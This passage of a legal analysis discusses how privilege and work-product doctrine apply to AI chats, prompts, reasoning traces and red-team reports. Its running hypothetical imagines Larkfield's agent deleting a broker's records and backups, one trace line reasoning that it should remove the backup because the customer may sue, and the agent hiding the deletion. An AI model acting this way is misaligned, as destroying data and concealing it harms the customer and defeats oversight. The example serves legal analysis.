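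An enterprise account with confidentiality terms solves only part of the problem, because an employee who asks the company's assistant a legal question without involving a lawyer is still not communicating with one. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) makes this point about business services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions, and suggests setting up legal chatbots as agents of counsel. Calling a chatbot an agent would not be enough. If staff use the same assistant for sales emails and legal questions, it resembles the regular accountants in *Adlman*, and the company will need records showing when the assistant was used on the lawyers' behalf.

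The company's lawyers should also check what the provider may do with the text it keeps. Storage alone probably does not destroy confidentiality, since email providers also store messages and lawyers can still use email for privileged communications. A broad right for the provider to disclose the stored text is a greater threat to confidentiality.

An agent that a legal department deploys raises a harder question about supervision. If Larkfield's in-house lawyer tells an agent to find out what went wrong, it might question staff by chat, collect logs and draft a report before any lawyer looks at its work that evening. The staff's answers have a fair claim to privilege, because a paralegal could have gathered them in the same way. But Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* advises that the attorney "must be directing every step", and an agent may take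 hundreds of steps that nobody has approved.

That standard seems too strict, since lawyers do not supervise paralegals minute by minute either. A more sensible test would be whether a lawyer set the task in order to give legal advice and then used the results for that purpose. Under either test, the privilege would not cover the existing logs that the agent collected.

### The proposal for an AI privilege

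Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a new "AI privilege" in June 2025, a few weeks after Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

The argument for protecting conversations with chatbots is that the law already protects similar conversations with professionals, because people would otherwise hold back. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that people often ask chatbots about legal worries, health concerns and emotional problems, in conversations that can feel private. People who ask a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer would probably gain the most from protection. McCormack and Klapper's argument would do little for them, because it only preserves a privilege that the user already has.

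The law professor Ira Robbins opposes the idea in "Against an AI Privilege", a November 2025 article. In a passage that Rakoff quotes, Robbins argues that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot cannot face a penalty comparable to a lawyer's disbarment for betraying a client.

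A legislature could partly meet this objection by giving the provider duties similar to a professional's. The loss of evidence is harder to fix. Courts read existing privileges narrowly because privileges keep relevant evidence out of a case, and one covering everything people type into chatbots would keep out far more. Such a privilege would also benefit the companies proposing it, as OpenAI's dispute with the publishers over users' chats illustrates.

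Such a privilege would not, on its own, stop a developer from voluntarily showing logs to a safety auditor it had hired, because a privilege limits only what courts and agencies can compel. But doctors and lawyers also owe a duty of confidence, and a law that placed the same duty on AI providers could prevent even voluntary sharing. The privilege itself would apply if a regulator used its legal powers to demand the logs. Both the duty and the privilege would therefore need an exception for safety audits, because an auditor who samples a million conversations cannot ask every user for consent.

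It also matters who would hold the privilege. Clients hold the attorney-client privilege, so users would naturally hold this one. In the Larkfield case, the user was the broker whose records the agent deleted, so a privilege held by users would give Larkfield no reason to withhold the trace from the broker. If developers held the privilege, Larkfield could refuse to produce the trace, and other developers could do the same whenever their products caused harm.

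### The engineer's chat

Under current law, the engineer's chat with the public assistant (record 4) is not privileged. Larkfield's claim is weaker than Heppner's because Heppner had lawyers and said he was preparing to talk to them, whereas the engineer had not yet spoken to one. A company's privilege can cover what employees tell its lawyers so that the company can get legal advice, but nobody at Larkfield had asked the engineer to do that.

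The chat would not be privileged under McCormack and Klapper's approach either. They first ask whether the information was privileged before it went into the tool, and nothing suggests that it came from a lawyer or that the engineer was preparing it for one. If the engineer had opted out of training, Larkfield would have a better argument on confidentiality, but the privilege claim would still fail on the other elements.

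Larkfield may reply that the engineer later forwarded the chat to its lawyer. The covering email may be privileged, but the original chat is not, and Larkfield should produce any copy it controls. If the chat exists only in the engineer's personal account, the broker can subpoena the engineer. Seeking the chat directly from the AI provider is riskier, as the plaintiffs in *Assini* found.

The broker should also ask when the engineer opened the chat, when Larkfield first consulted a lawyer about the incident, and whether a lawyer had told staff to use the assistant. If a lawyer genuinely gave that instruction before the chat, Larkfield would have an argument under *Kovel*. Otherwise, its best argument is that the engineer wrote the chat because a lawsuit was likely, which could make it work product even though no lawyer was involved.

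## Judging a claim that AI prompts and outputs are lawyers' work product

Companies often claim work product protection when a privilege claim fails, as Larkfield may do with the engineer's chat. In federal court, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) governs the work product claim even where state law governs privilege. State courts apply their own versions of the rule.

### *Hickman v. Taylor* and Rule 26(b)(3)

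The US Supreme Court established the work-product doctrine in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). A tugboat sank in the Delaware River in 1943, killing five of its nine crew. The owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors, took signed statements from them and made notes of other conversations. When the estate of one of the dead men sued, it demanded all these papers.

The Court held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because the survivors were witnesses and not the lawyer's clients, but it still refused the demand for the lawyer's papers. The survivors had already testified at a public hearing and anyone could still interview them, so the estate did not need the papers to learn what had happened. The Court feared that lawyers would stop writing things down if opponents could routinely demand their files. But a plaintiff with a real need, such as one who could no longer reach the witnesses,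 might still obtain them.

Rule 26(b)(3) now governs these claims and protects documents "prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial" by or for a party or its representative. Before 1970, some courts protected only what lawyers had prepared. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) explains that the drafters amended the rule that year specifically to cover material prepared by or for the party itself.

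Even when the other side shows substantial need and undue hardship, the judge must protect the "mental impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal theories" of the party's lawyer or other representative about the litigation. Suppose Larkfield's lawyer writes in a note, "The monitor flagged two commands at 2 a.m. We should argue that the broker's instructions were ambiguous." If the broker makes that showing, the judge can order Larkfield to produce the first sentence and black out the second. Larkfield must still disclose the time of the alerts if asked, even if the judge protects the whole note.

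### Prompts that lawyers write

Courts have had the least difficulty with prompts written by lawyers. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a group of authors accused OpenAI of training its models on their books. Before suing, their lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions about the books, and they attached some of the answers to the complaint. OpenAI wanted the rest of the tests, including any with results that hurt the authors' case. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce them, but District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín largely reversed the order. She held that the lawyers' prompts were opinion work product because they showed how the lawyers had thought about questioning the model. The authors had to produce only the prompts and account settings behind the examples in the complaint.

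A judge in the same federal district took a similar view in *Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright suit over song lyrics. The law firm Dechert cites the ruling as authority that both prompts and AI settings can be attorney work product. Settings can change a model's answers, so a lawyer's choice of settings may reveal what the lawyer was testing for.

These rulings let a party show its best results and withhold the rest. If Larkfield's lawyer reruns the broker's job a hundred times and shows the judge three runs in which the agent asked permission before deleting anything, *Tremblay* would help the broker get the prompts and settings for those three runs but not for the other 97. The broker's best response is to run its own tests on the same version of the model.

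### People who use AI without a lawyer's direction

The courts divide over prompts that a party writes on its own initiative. In *Heppner*, Rakoff assumed that the defendant had prepared his Claude reports because he expected litigation, but refused to protect them. No lawyer had asked for the reports, and Heppner's lawyers conceded that the reports had affected their strategy later but did not reflect it when he wrote them. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and these documents revealed none. In a passage quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the prosecutors had accepted that the analysis "might be different" if a lawyer had directed the searches.

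*Warner v. Gilbarco* had the opposite outcome. Sohyon Warner sued her former employer for discrimination and retaliation, and used ChatGPT to answer legal questions and draft filings. She started with a lawyer but was representing herself when the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand. According to Dechert, he found that the material was not discoverable, that the request was disproportionate to the needs of the case, and that the work product doctrine protected the material in any event. Mukhi and colleagues report his view that production would have exposed Warner's own mental impressions. He also thought the company's theory would "nullify" the protection in almost every modern drafting program.

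*Morgan* is the fuller authority, because the first two of Patti's grounds would have been enough without the third. Archie Morgan, who was also suing a former employer and representing himself, refused to name the AI tool he was using. Dominguez Braswell held that Rule 26(b)(3) covered his use of AI, relying mainly on its wording, which protects material prepared by a party and does not mention lawyers. She added that courts had long protected the diaries and notes of people who represent themselves. She still ordered Morgan to name the tool, because he could not explain how its name would reveal his strategy.

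Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case, to which the civil rule does not apply. That answer is incomplete because Rakoff also said he disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case in which a magistrate judge had protected a plaintiff's communications without requiring proof that a lawyer directed the work. His reasoning would therefore apply to civil cases too, where it is hard to reconcile with the rule's text. Her stronger distinction is that Heppner had lawyers and worked apart from them, while the litigant before her represented himself. Someone who represents himself is both party and advocate, so his notes are the closest thing he has to a lawyer's notes.

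That leaves represented parties in civil cases, such as Larkfield. The closest ruling is *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, from the Texas Business Court in June 2026. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) explains that the person using ChatGPT was a principal of the company, neither a lawyer nor someone representing himself. Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately and protected most of them under the Texas rule, which, like the federal one, covers material prepared by or for a party. He ordered the company to produce the pages that were not work product. But The Texas Lawbook notes that the ruling is a non-final minute entry, so it indicates how that court approaches the question but does not settle it.

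Larkfield's engineer is in a weaker position than the principal in *Tate*. An employee's document can count as the company's, but Larkfield would have to show that the engineer was helping it prepare for a lawsuit, not just worrying about one. That would be harder to show if the engineer opened the chat before the broker threatened to sue. A judge who follows *Heppner* would reject the claim because no lawyer asked for the chat. Larkfield would face a further obstacle in a New York state court, because Fischer states in *Assini* that a party must have prepared the material "solely" in anticipation of litigation.

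Even if Larkfield wins, the engineer's description of the night's events gets only the weaker protection. The broker would normally have to question the engineer under oath before claiming a substantial need for the chat. If the engineer can no longer remember what happened, the broker's argument is much stronger.

### Whether the AI system is a tool or a third party

Patti described AI programs as "tools, not persons", even if they have "administrators somewhere in the background". On this view, typing into ChatGPT does not count as disclosure to a third party. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* identifies whether AI is treated as a tool or a third party as a major difference between *Warner* and *Heppner*.

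In *Heppner*, Rakoff treated Claude and Anthropic as outsiders when he ruled on privilege, but his work product ruling does not depend on that. He found that the material had no work product protection, so he did not hold that Heppner had waived it by using Claude. In other cases, calling the AI provider a third party would not settle the question either, because disclosure normally waives work product protection only when it is made to an opponent or to someone likely to pass the material to one. Dominguez Braswell accepted that a company was collecting what Morgan typed, but she compared this to Gmail and found it highly unlikely that the text would reach his opponent without a court order.

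A work-product claim is harder to make when the AI provider is the opponent. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* typed their prompts into a service run by the company they were about to sue, but they kept most of their protection. Still, a company that may later blame its model supplier should avoid using that supplier's chatbot to plan its case.

Judges treat AI services differently when a party gives them the other side's confidential documents. Smith (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*, reports that the amended protective order in *Morgan* bars parties from entering confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on the text and, with narrow exceptions, disclosing it. In *Tate*, the company had to disclose all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an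 AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes a December 2026 ruling that goes further, *Airbnb v. Tillman*. The defendant had let OpenAI's Codex program work in a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to an AI tool, and that he had broken the protective order by doing so without first certifying the required safeguards.

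The broker can use this to frame its requests. A demand for every prompt Larkfield's staff wrote about the dispute is likely to fail. A request for the names of the AI tools they used and a list of the broker's own documents they gave to those tools has a much better chance. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports a similar outcome in a copyright case by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against the AI company Midjourney. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their own AI use, but found Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or barred by work-product protection.

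### Prompts used by an expert witness

An expert witness has to let the other side test how they reached their opinion. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, describes an expert who used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over a fatal explosion. The article takes its title from the prompts, and an instruction like that suggests that the expert chose the conclusion first.

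The leading ruling on such prompts is in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, also captioned *v. Equilon Enterprises*, a pollution case about a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. The foundation hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, as an expert witness. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out potentially relevant documents from those the defendants produced. Oreskes testified that she used AI "as a sieve".

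Shell and the other defendants asked for the prompts. The foundation relied on an agreement between the parties that excluded experts' "notes, drafts, or communications" from discovery, and said that in any case Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts. On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that he considered narrowing down the documents part of the expert's method and found the agreement not clear enough to exclude prompts. He also found that the defendants had good reason to doubt the claim that there were no prompts, because Kaurov had used the word "prompt[s]" in a sworn declaration.

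The foundation objected, and the district court suspended the order while it considered the matter. According to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026), the foundation argued, among other things, that Farrish had applied the general test of relevance instead of the narrower rule on what experts must disclose. Mayer Brown itself thought the order rested on thin precedent.

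District Judge Vernon Oliver rejected every objection in November and affirmed the order in full. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) dates the affirmance to 20 November but also lists the order as signed on 6 and 11 November, so the court's docket is the safer source for the date. Oliver added a second ground, which answers the complaint about the wrong test. Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to state the basis for the expert's opinions, and he held that the prompts used to decide which documents Oreskes would review were part of that basis. An expert in a similar position would therefore have to disclose such prompts with the report, even if no one requested them.

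The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply, but it may have little to hand over. It told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and Minerva26 reports that no complete record exists. Farrish ordered the foundation to either disclose the prompts or swear that it has none, and Dechert notes that he warned sanctions could follow if such a statement proves untrue. The defendants are also challenging Oreskes's evidence as unreliable, and a missing record of how her team chose the documents may help them.

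Farrish's order covers prompts and queries. It does not mention the model's reasoning, but Oliver's second ground could extend to it. If an expert sorts documents with a model that writes a reasoning trace, the trace may record why the model rejected a particular email. That record seems at least as close to the basis of the expert's opinion as the prompt is. An expert working for the broker or for Larkfield should therefore save the prompts, the outputs and any reasoning the provider makes available before the provider's retention period ends.

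### Whether a model's reasoning can count as mental impressions

The rulings above, and those in Baker Donelson's survey of the 2026 decisions, concern people's prompts and models' answers. None concerns a raw reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes between the two.

A court can give basic protection to a trace produced for a lawyer without deciding whether a model has a mind. If Larkfield's lawyer asks a model to assess the broker's claim, the resulting trace is a document prepared for a party because of litigation. It is still unclear whether the trace also gets the much stronger protection that Rule 26(b)(3) gives to mental impressions, opinions and legal theories.

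The argument for stronger protection starts with the unfair advantage the broker could gain by reading the trace. A junior lawyer's memo on the weak points in Larkfield's defence would receive that protection. A model given the same task might write much the same analysis, including arguments it considered and dropped, and reading it would give the broker the same advantage. The rule also covers "conclusions" and "opinions", and a line such as "the ambiguity argument is weak because the instructions were clear" is a conclusion in ordinary English, whoever or whatever wrote it. Finally, if courts gave a model's analysis less protection than a junior lawyer's, lawyers would have a reason to avoid using models for sensitive work, much as the *Hickman* Court feared that lawyers would stop taking notes.

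However, the rule protects the thinking of a party's lawyer "or other representative", and a model is probably neither. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it. *Warner* also makes the stronger claim harder to defend, because a company that calls the AI system a mere tool to avoid waiver cannot easily also call it a representative with opinions of its own.

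The second argument fits the rule's text better, but lawyers can protect most of what matters to them without winning the first. In a trace, a model often restates the request and works out what the user wants. A line such as "counsel wants to know whether we can blame the broker's instructions" reveals the lawyer's thinking, so the rule protects it. *Tremblay* supports this approach, as does *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), in which a federal appeals court protected a lawyer's selection of documents from among thousands because the selection could reveal strategy.

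A judge could read an AI's reasoning trace in private, remove the passages that show what the lawyer asked or thought, and treat the rest as ordinary work product. This would work well for a factual chronology. If the lawyer's questions shape every paragraph of a long analysis, though, the judge might reasonably protect the whole trace.

A court can reject a work-product claim over a trace produced in ordinary operation without deciding whether models have mental impressions. An agent that tidies a database writes its trace to do that job, and the notes to the 1970 amendment exclude material assembled in the ordinary course of business. Even if a court decided that models do have mental impressions, those impressions would be protected only if they concerned the litigation and appeared in a document prepared because of it.

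The case would be hardest if the agent had written, during the job, "the customer may sue over this, so I should remove the backup". The trace would then mention a lawsuit before anyone at Larkfield had thought of one. But the agent would still have written the text to carry out the job, not to help Larkfield prepare a defence. The work-product doctrine is also meant to let lawyers prepare honestly for trial, so it is a poor fit for a passage about hiding evidence.

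### The lawyer's AI analysis and the agent's trace

Larkfield can withhold the AI analysis of the incident (record 5). Its lawyer asked for the analysis because of the broker's threat, so the claim passes even Rakoff's test. The lawyer's prompts and the assessment of Larkfield's chances should get the strongest protection, at least where the assessment reflects the lawyer's own questions and theories. A plain timeline of the night gets weaker protection, but the broker would struggle to show a substantial need for it while the logs and alerts are available.

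That could change if Larkfield's systems deleted the original trace on schedule and the analysis quotes 30 lines from it. The broker could then argue that it has no other way to learn what the agent wrote, which is the kind of need that can justify disclosure under *Hickman*. The judge could order Larkfield to produce the quotations but let it withhold the commentary.

Larkfield can also lose protection by how it uses the analysis. If it gives the document to an expert witness who relies on it, the broker can ask for the facts and data the expert considered. If it quotes favourable findings to the judge, the broker may argue that fairness requires Larkfield to produce the material behind them. If its engineers use the analysis to repair the product, the broker may argue that Larkfield would have commissioned it anyway, which raises the separate problem of documents with two purposes.

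The work product claim fails for the agent's trace (record 1) because the agent wrote it during a routine job, before the broker complained or any lawyer was involved. Sending a copy to Larkfield's lawyer afterwards does not make the trace work product. If the lawyer marks the 40 lines that seem most important, Larkfield may be able to withhold the marked copy under *Sporck*, but it cannot use those markings to withhold a clean copy.

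## Getting at the facts when lawyers run the safety investigation

Larkfield has a weaker privilege claim over the red-team report (record 6) than over its lawyer's analysis, because the report served both legal and engineering purposes. An outside law firm commissioned it, and Larkfield's engineers then used it to repair the agent. Companies often arrange incident reviews and safety tests this way. Some need legal advice about the results. If testers find that an agent deletes backups, for example, the company has to know whether to warn customers and whether its contracts make it liable. Companies also hope that a report written for a lawyer will stay out of court.

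When a lawyer runs the investigation, privilege can protect what employees tell the lawyer and what the lawyer advises, but it does not protect the facts of what happened or records that existed before the lawyer arrived.

### Facts and communications

The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, was paying foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent managers a confidential questionnaire and interviewed employees. When the tax authorities demanded the answers, a lower court held that the privilege covered only the senior people who would act on the lawyer's advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because more junior employees often have the information the lawyer needs, and it held that the questionnaire answers were privileged.

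But the Court also held that the privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. Employees cannot refuse to disclose something they know merely because they have told a lawyer about it. The tax authorities could still question the people who had filled in the questionnaires, and the Court did not think the inconvenience of doing so was a reason to hand over the lawyer's file.

### Documents with both legal and business purposes

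Courts use different tests for a document that a company wanted for both legal and business reasons. For work product, many federal courts ask whether the company prepared it "because of" expected litigation. Judge James Boasberg (2021) explains in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* that a document fails this test if the company would have created it "in substantially similar form" anyway, even when the company was right to expect a lawsuit.

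Attorney-client privilege protects communications made for legal advice, whether or not anyone expects litigation. In *In re Grand Jury* (2021), a company and a law firm had withheld documents about an owner's taxes from a grand jury. They asked the federal appeals court for the western states to apply the "because of" test to privilege as well. The court refused, partly because companies would have a reason to add lawyers to every business decision. It adopted the "primary purpose" test, under which the judge decides whether the main purpose of the communication was legal advice.

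The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had interpreted the privilege more broadly in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014). A former employee accused the military contractor of defrauding the government and wanted the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them, because defence regulations required such investigations whether or not anyone wanted legal advice. The appeals court reversed, holding that legal advice need only be "one of the significant purposes" of the communication for the privilege to apply.

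The western court left open whether it would follow *Kellogg*. The Supreme Court agreed to hear *In re Grand Jury* but dismissed the case in January 2023 without deciding it, so the difference remains. That difference would matter if Larkfield wrote to its law firm mainly to plan repairs but also, sincerely, to learn whether it was liable. The letter would probably be privileged under *Kellogg* but probably not under a strict primary purpose test. If state law governs the broker's claim, the judge will apply that state's version of the test.

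### Reports on data breaches

Lawsuits over stolen data are the closest precedents for a red-team report. In these cases, too, a law firm hired technical specialists, who examined a system and wrote down what was wrong with it.

Capital One, a bank, had kept the security company Mandiant on contract since 2015 to get help quickly after an attack. After confirming a breach in July 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would report to the lawyers. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted in June 2020 that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant began work. It still ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the lawyers. The old and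 new agreements described the same services. Capital One had paid Mandiant from an existing business retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled the payments as legal expenses. It had also sent the report to its outside accountants and, according to Willkie (2020), to four federal regulators and about fifty employees.

A 2017 cyberattack on the law firm Clark Hill exposed confidential information belonging to a client, Guo Wengui. When Guo sued, the firm claimed that its usual security supplier, eSentire, had investigated in order to restore the business, while its outside lawyers had hired Duff & Phelps for a separate investigation solely to help them give legal advice. Judge Boasberg found little evidence of two investigations. The evidence of eSentire's work stopped at about the time Duff & Phelps arrived, and only Duff & Phelps produced a report. Clark Hill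 had shared that report, which contained pages of advice on improving security, with its IT staff and the FBI.

Boasberg also rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege, although he sits in Washington, where *Kellogg* is binding. He cited that case only for its definition of the privilege. Because a consultant wrote the report, he asked whether the consultant had helped the lawyer understand the client's information, as the accountant in *Kovel* had. He concluded that Clark Hill had really wanted Duff & Phelps's expertise in cybersecurity. A company that commissions a red team will often face the same objection, even in a court that applies *Kellogg*'s generous test.

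Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania, lost a similar dispute in 2021. Its law firm had hired the investigators Kroll after security alerts suggested an intrusion, but Rutter's paid Kroll directly. Kroll's contract described its task as finding out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data, and how much. The company's own witness testified that he was not expecting lawsuits at the time and that Kroll would have done the work regardless. The judge found that the report set out facts and not legal advice, so neither protection applied.

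Companies have won privilege disputes when the investigation for their lawyers was actually separate from the ordinary one. The retailer Target ran one inquiry to learn how a breach had happened and gave the other side its results, while a separate team informed its lawyers. The credit bureau Experian did not give the full report to its own incident response team, which helped persuade a judge that the report was prepared for the lawsuit.

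Lawyers have drawn a lesson from these rulings that is bad for safety. A post on LexBlog about the Clark Hill ruling advises companies to leave recommendations for repairs out of the lawyers' report and to show the report only to people who need it for legal advice. A red-team report is therefore easiest to protect when it contains no advice on fixing the agent and the engineers never see it. A company that follows this advice in good faith has to pay for a second report that its engineers can use, and the other side can normally obtain the second report.

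### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

A dispute over two datasets that OpenAI deleted tested how much a company can say about a decision while keeping its lawyers' part in it secret. Stein (2026) sets out the history in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that hosts copies of books. OpenAI turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Authors later sued for copyright infringement and asked for the datasets.

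In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers wrote to the authors that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", and they repeated this in a letter to the court in April. In January 2025 the authors asked Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer testifying for the company, about this explanation. Trinh said lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further. At a hearing in May, OpenAI said it would not stop the authors from exploring non-use as a cause, so Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered more testimony. In June OpenAI purported to withdraw the two letters and replace them with versions that omitted non-use as a reason. When Trinh testified again in July, counsel told him not to answer even a question about "nonprivileged facts". Five days later OpenAI wrote that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

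Wang first considered OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI had withheld an entire Slack conversation about deleting LibGen, and *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes her ruling on it. Most of the messages contained no request for legal advice, so adding a lawyer who says nothing does not make a discussion among engineers privileged. Counsel's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", and Wang held that the name change was not privileged either.

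On 24 November 2025 Wang went further and held that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion, and over internal references to LibGen. She reasoned that OpenAI had disclosed one of its supposedly privileged reasons for the deletion, non-use, while withholding the rest, had made its privilege claims a "moving target", and had put its good faith at issue by denying wilful copyright infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that she also thought it "strains credulity" to call the reasons privileged at all, because the privilege does not protect facts. She ordered OpenAI to produce the communications and make each lawyer available for two hours of questioning.

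In an objection filed with District Judge Sidney Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that "due to their non-use" meant only that the company had deleted the datasets after it stopped using them. That is a strained reading of "due to". In their reply, the Class Plaintiffs (2025) counted five inconsistent positions from OpenAI in twenty months. Stein said at the January hearing that OpenAI's wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

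Stein nevertheless set Wang's order aside on 6 February 2026. He found that the statement about non-use revealed no legal advice, so it could not waive privilege. He also found that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers, even if some of its later wording was "inartful". He called it "improper" to instruct Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts, but did not think this justified stripping OpenAI of the privilege.

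The authors can still test OpenAI's explanation against other evidence. They say they have since learned that the datasets were in use when OpenAI deleted them, but OpenAI says it had stopped training models on them. Usage records and engineers' testimony could show who is right without anyone reading lawyers' emails.

### Putting legal advice at issue

Stein's third disagreement with Wang concerned at-issue waiver, which prevents a party from relying on its lawyers' advice while hiding what they advised. Wang had reasoned that denying wilful infringement amounts to claiming good faith. Stein held that it does not, because the authors had to prove wilfulness and OpenAI could argue that they had failed to. Copyright law also treats wilfulness and good faith separately. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and a defendant that proves its own good faith may get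 the damages reduced to $200.

A defendant waives the privilege only if it relies on privileged advice, for example by claiming that it believed its conduct was lawful. OpenAI had promised not to make that defence. Stein allowed it to dispute wilfulness with other facts, but warned that testimony about its employees' belief that they were acting lawfully would waive the privilege.

OpenAI therefore gave up the chance to tell a jury that it thought it was acting legally, in order to keep its secrecy. Larkfield faces the same choice. Its lawyers' advice stays protected if it merely denies that it was careless. But if its chief executive testifies that the company released the agent because its law firm had reviewed the tests and found no legal problem, the broker can ask for that review and the communications behind it.

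### Advice that furthers a crime or fraud

The authors also invoked the crime-fraud exception, under which the privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. In New York's federal courts, the party invoking the exception must show probable cause to believe that the communication furthered the crime or fraud and was intended to help commit or conceal it. The authors argued that OpenAI had deleted the datasets to hide piracy and destroy evidence.

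Wang rejected the argument because the lawyers' communications about deletion came after the alleged crime of downloading the books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) used similar reasoning that September in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another copyright case. Timing alone seems a weak answer, since the New York test also covers concealment, and people usually conceal a crime after committing it. Stein upheld Wang's conclusion because the authors lacked evidence of such a purpose. He found the conclusion especially sound because OpenAI had since recovered copies of the datasets and handed them over. The authors say those copies are incomplete.

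Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C. took a much broader view of the exception in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al*, a consumer protection case against the owner of Facebook and Instagram. She read four internal documents from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers passed on lawyers' advice about studies of teenagers. Meta was already facing related lawsuits, and the lawyers had told the researchers, among other things, to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work. In October 2025 Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to "obfuscate" its liability, and ordered it to produce the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta replied that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

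Two California courts read the same four documents and disagreed with her. A state judge in Los Angeles held that lawyers may advise on the direction of research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, so long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The federal court handling the related lawsuits found that Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, and ordered Meta to produce them. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes that court's explanation that the changes were "discoverable from simple comparison". The court left the plaintiffs free to try again if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. Berman dates the federal ruling to 5 June 2026, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) already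 cited an order of 12 January.

That brief supported Meta's attempt to overturn Williams's ruling. The two business groups argued that lawyers routinely advise companies on how to word documents, and that under her approach any advice on reducing legal risk could count as misconduct. Williams had already refused to reconsider. On 16 July 2026 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals declined to intervene. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court said it could do so only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. Her order stands, but the appeals court did not hold that she was right.

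The California approach is the safer guide to what most judges would do. If Larkfield's lawyer told an engineer to change "the agent hid the deletion" to "the agent did not report the deletion", the advice would probably stay privileged, as long as the earlier draft survives. If the broker had already threatened to sue and the lawyer told the engineer to erase the test runs in which the agent deleted backups, the exception would probably apply. The broker should ask for the version history of every ordinary engineering document about the agent.

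### The attempt to protect self-criticism

Some companies have argued for a separate privilege that would apply without a lawyer's involvement. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed patients' treatment, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another frankly if patients' lawyers could read what they said. Defendants in other industries then claimed a general privilege for "self-critical analysis", which would cover honest reviews of their own safety failures.

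Organizations that claim a self-critical privilege against government agencies have mostly lost. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a similar privilege for universities' confidential assessments of professors. The Court was reluctant to invent a privilege where Congress had weighed the competing interests and provided none, and it doubted that disclosure would make reviews much less candid. The federal appeals court in Washington had already noted in *FTC v. TRW* (1980) that courts consistently refused to apply the self-critical privilege against a government agency.

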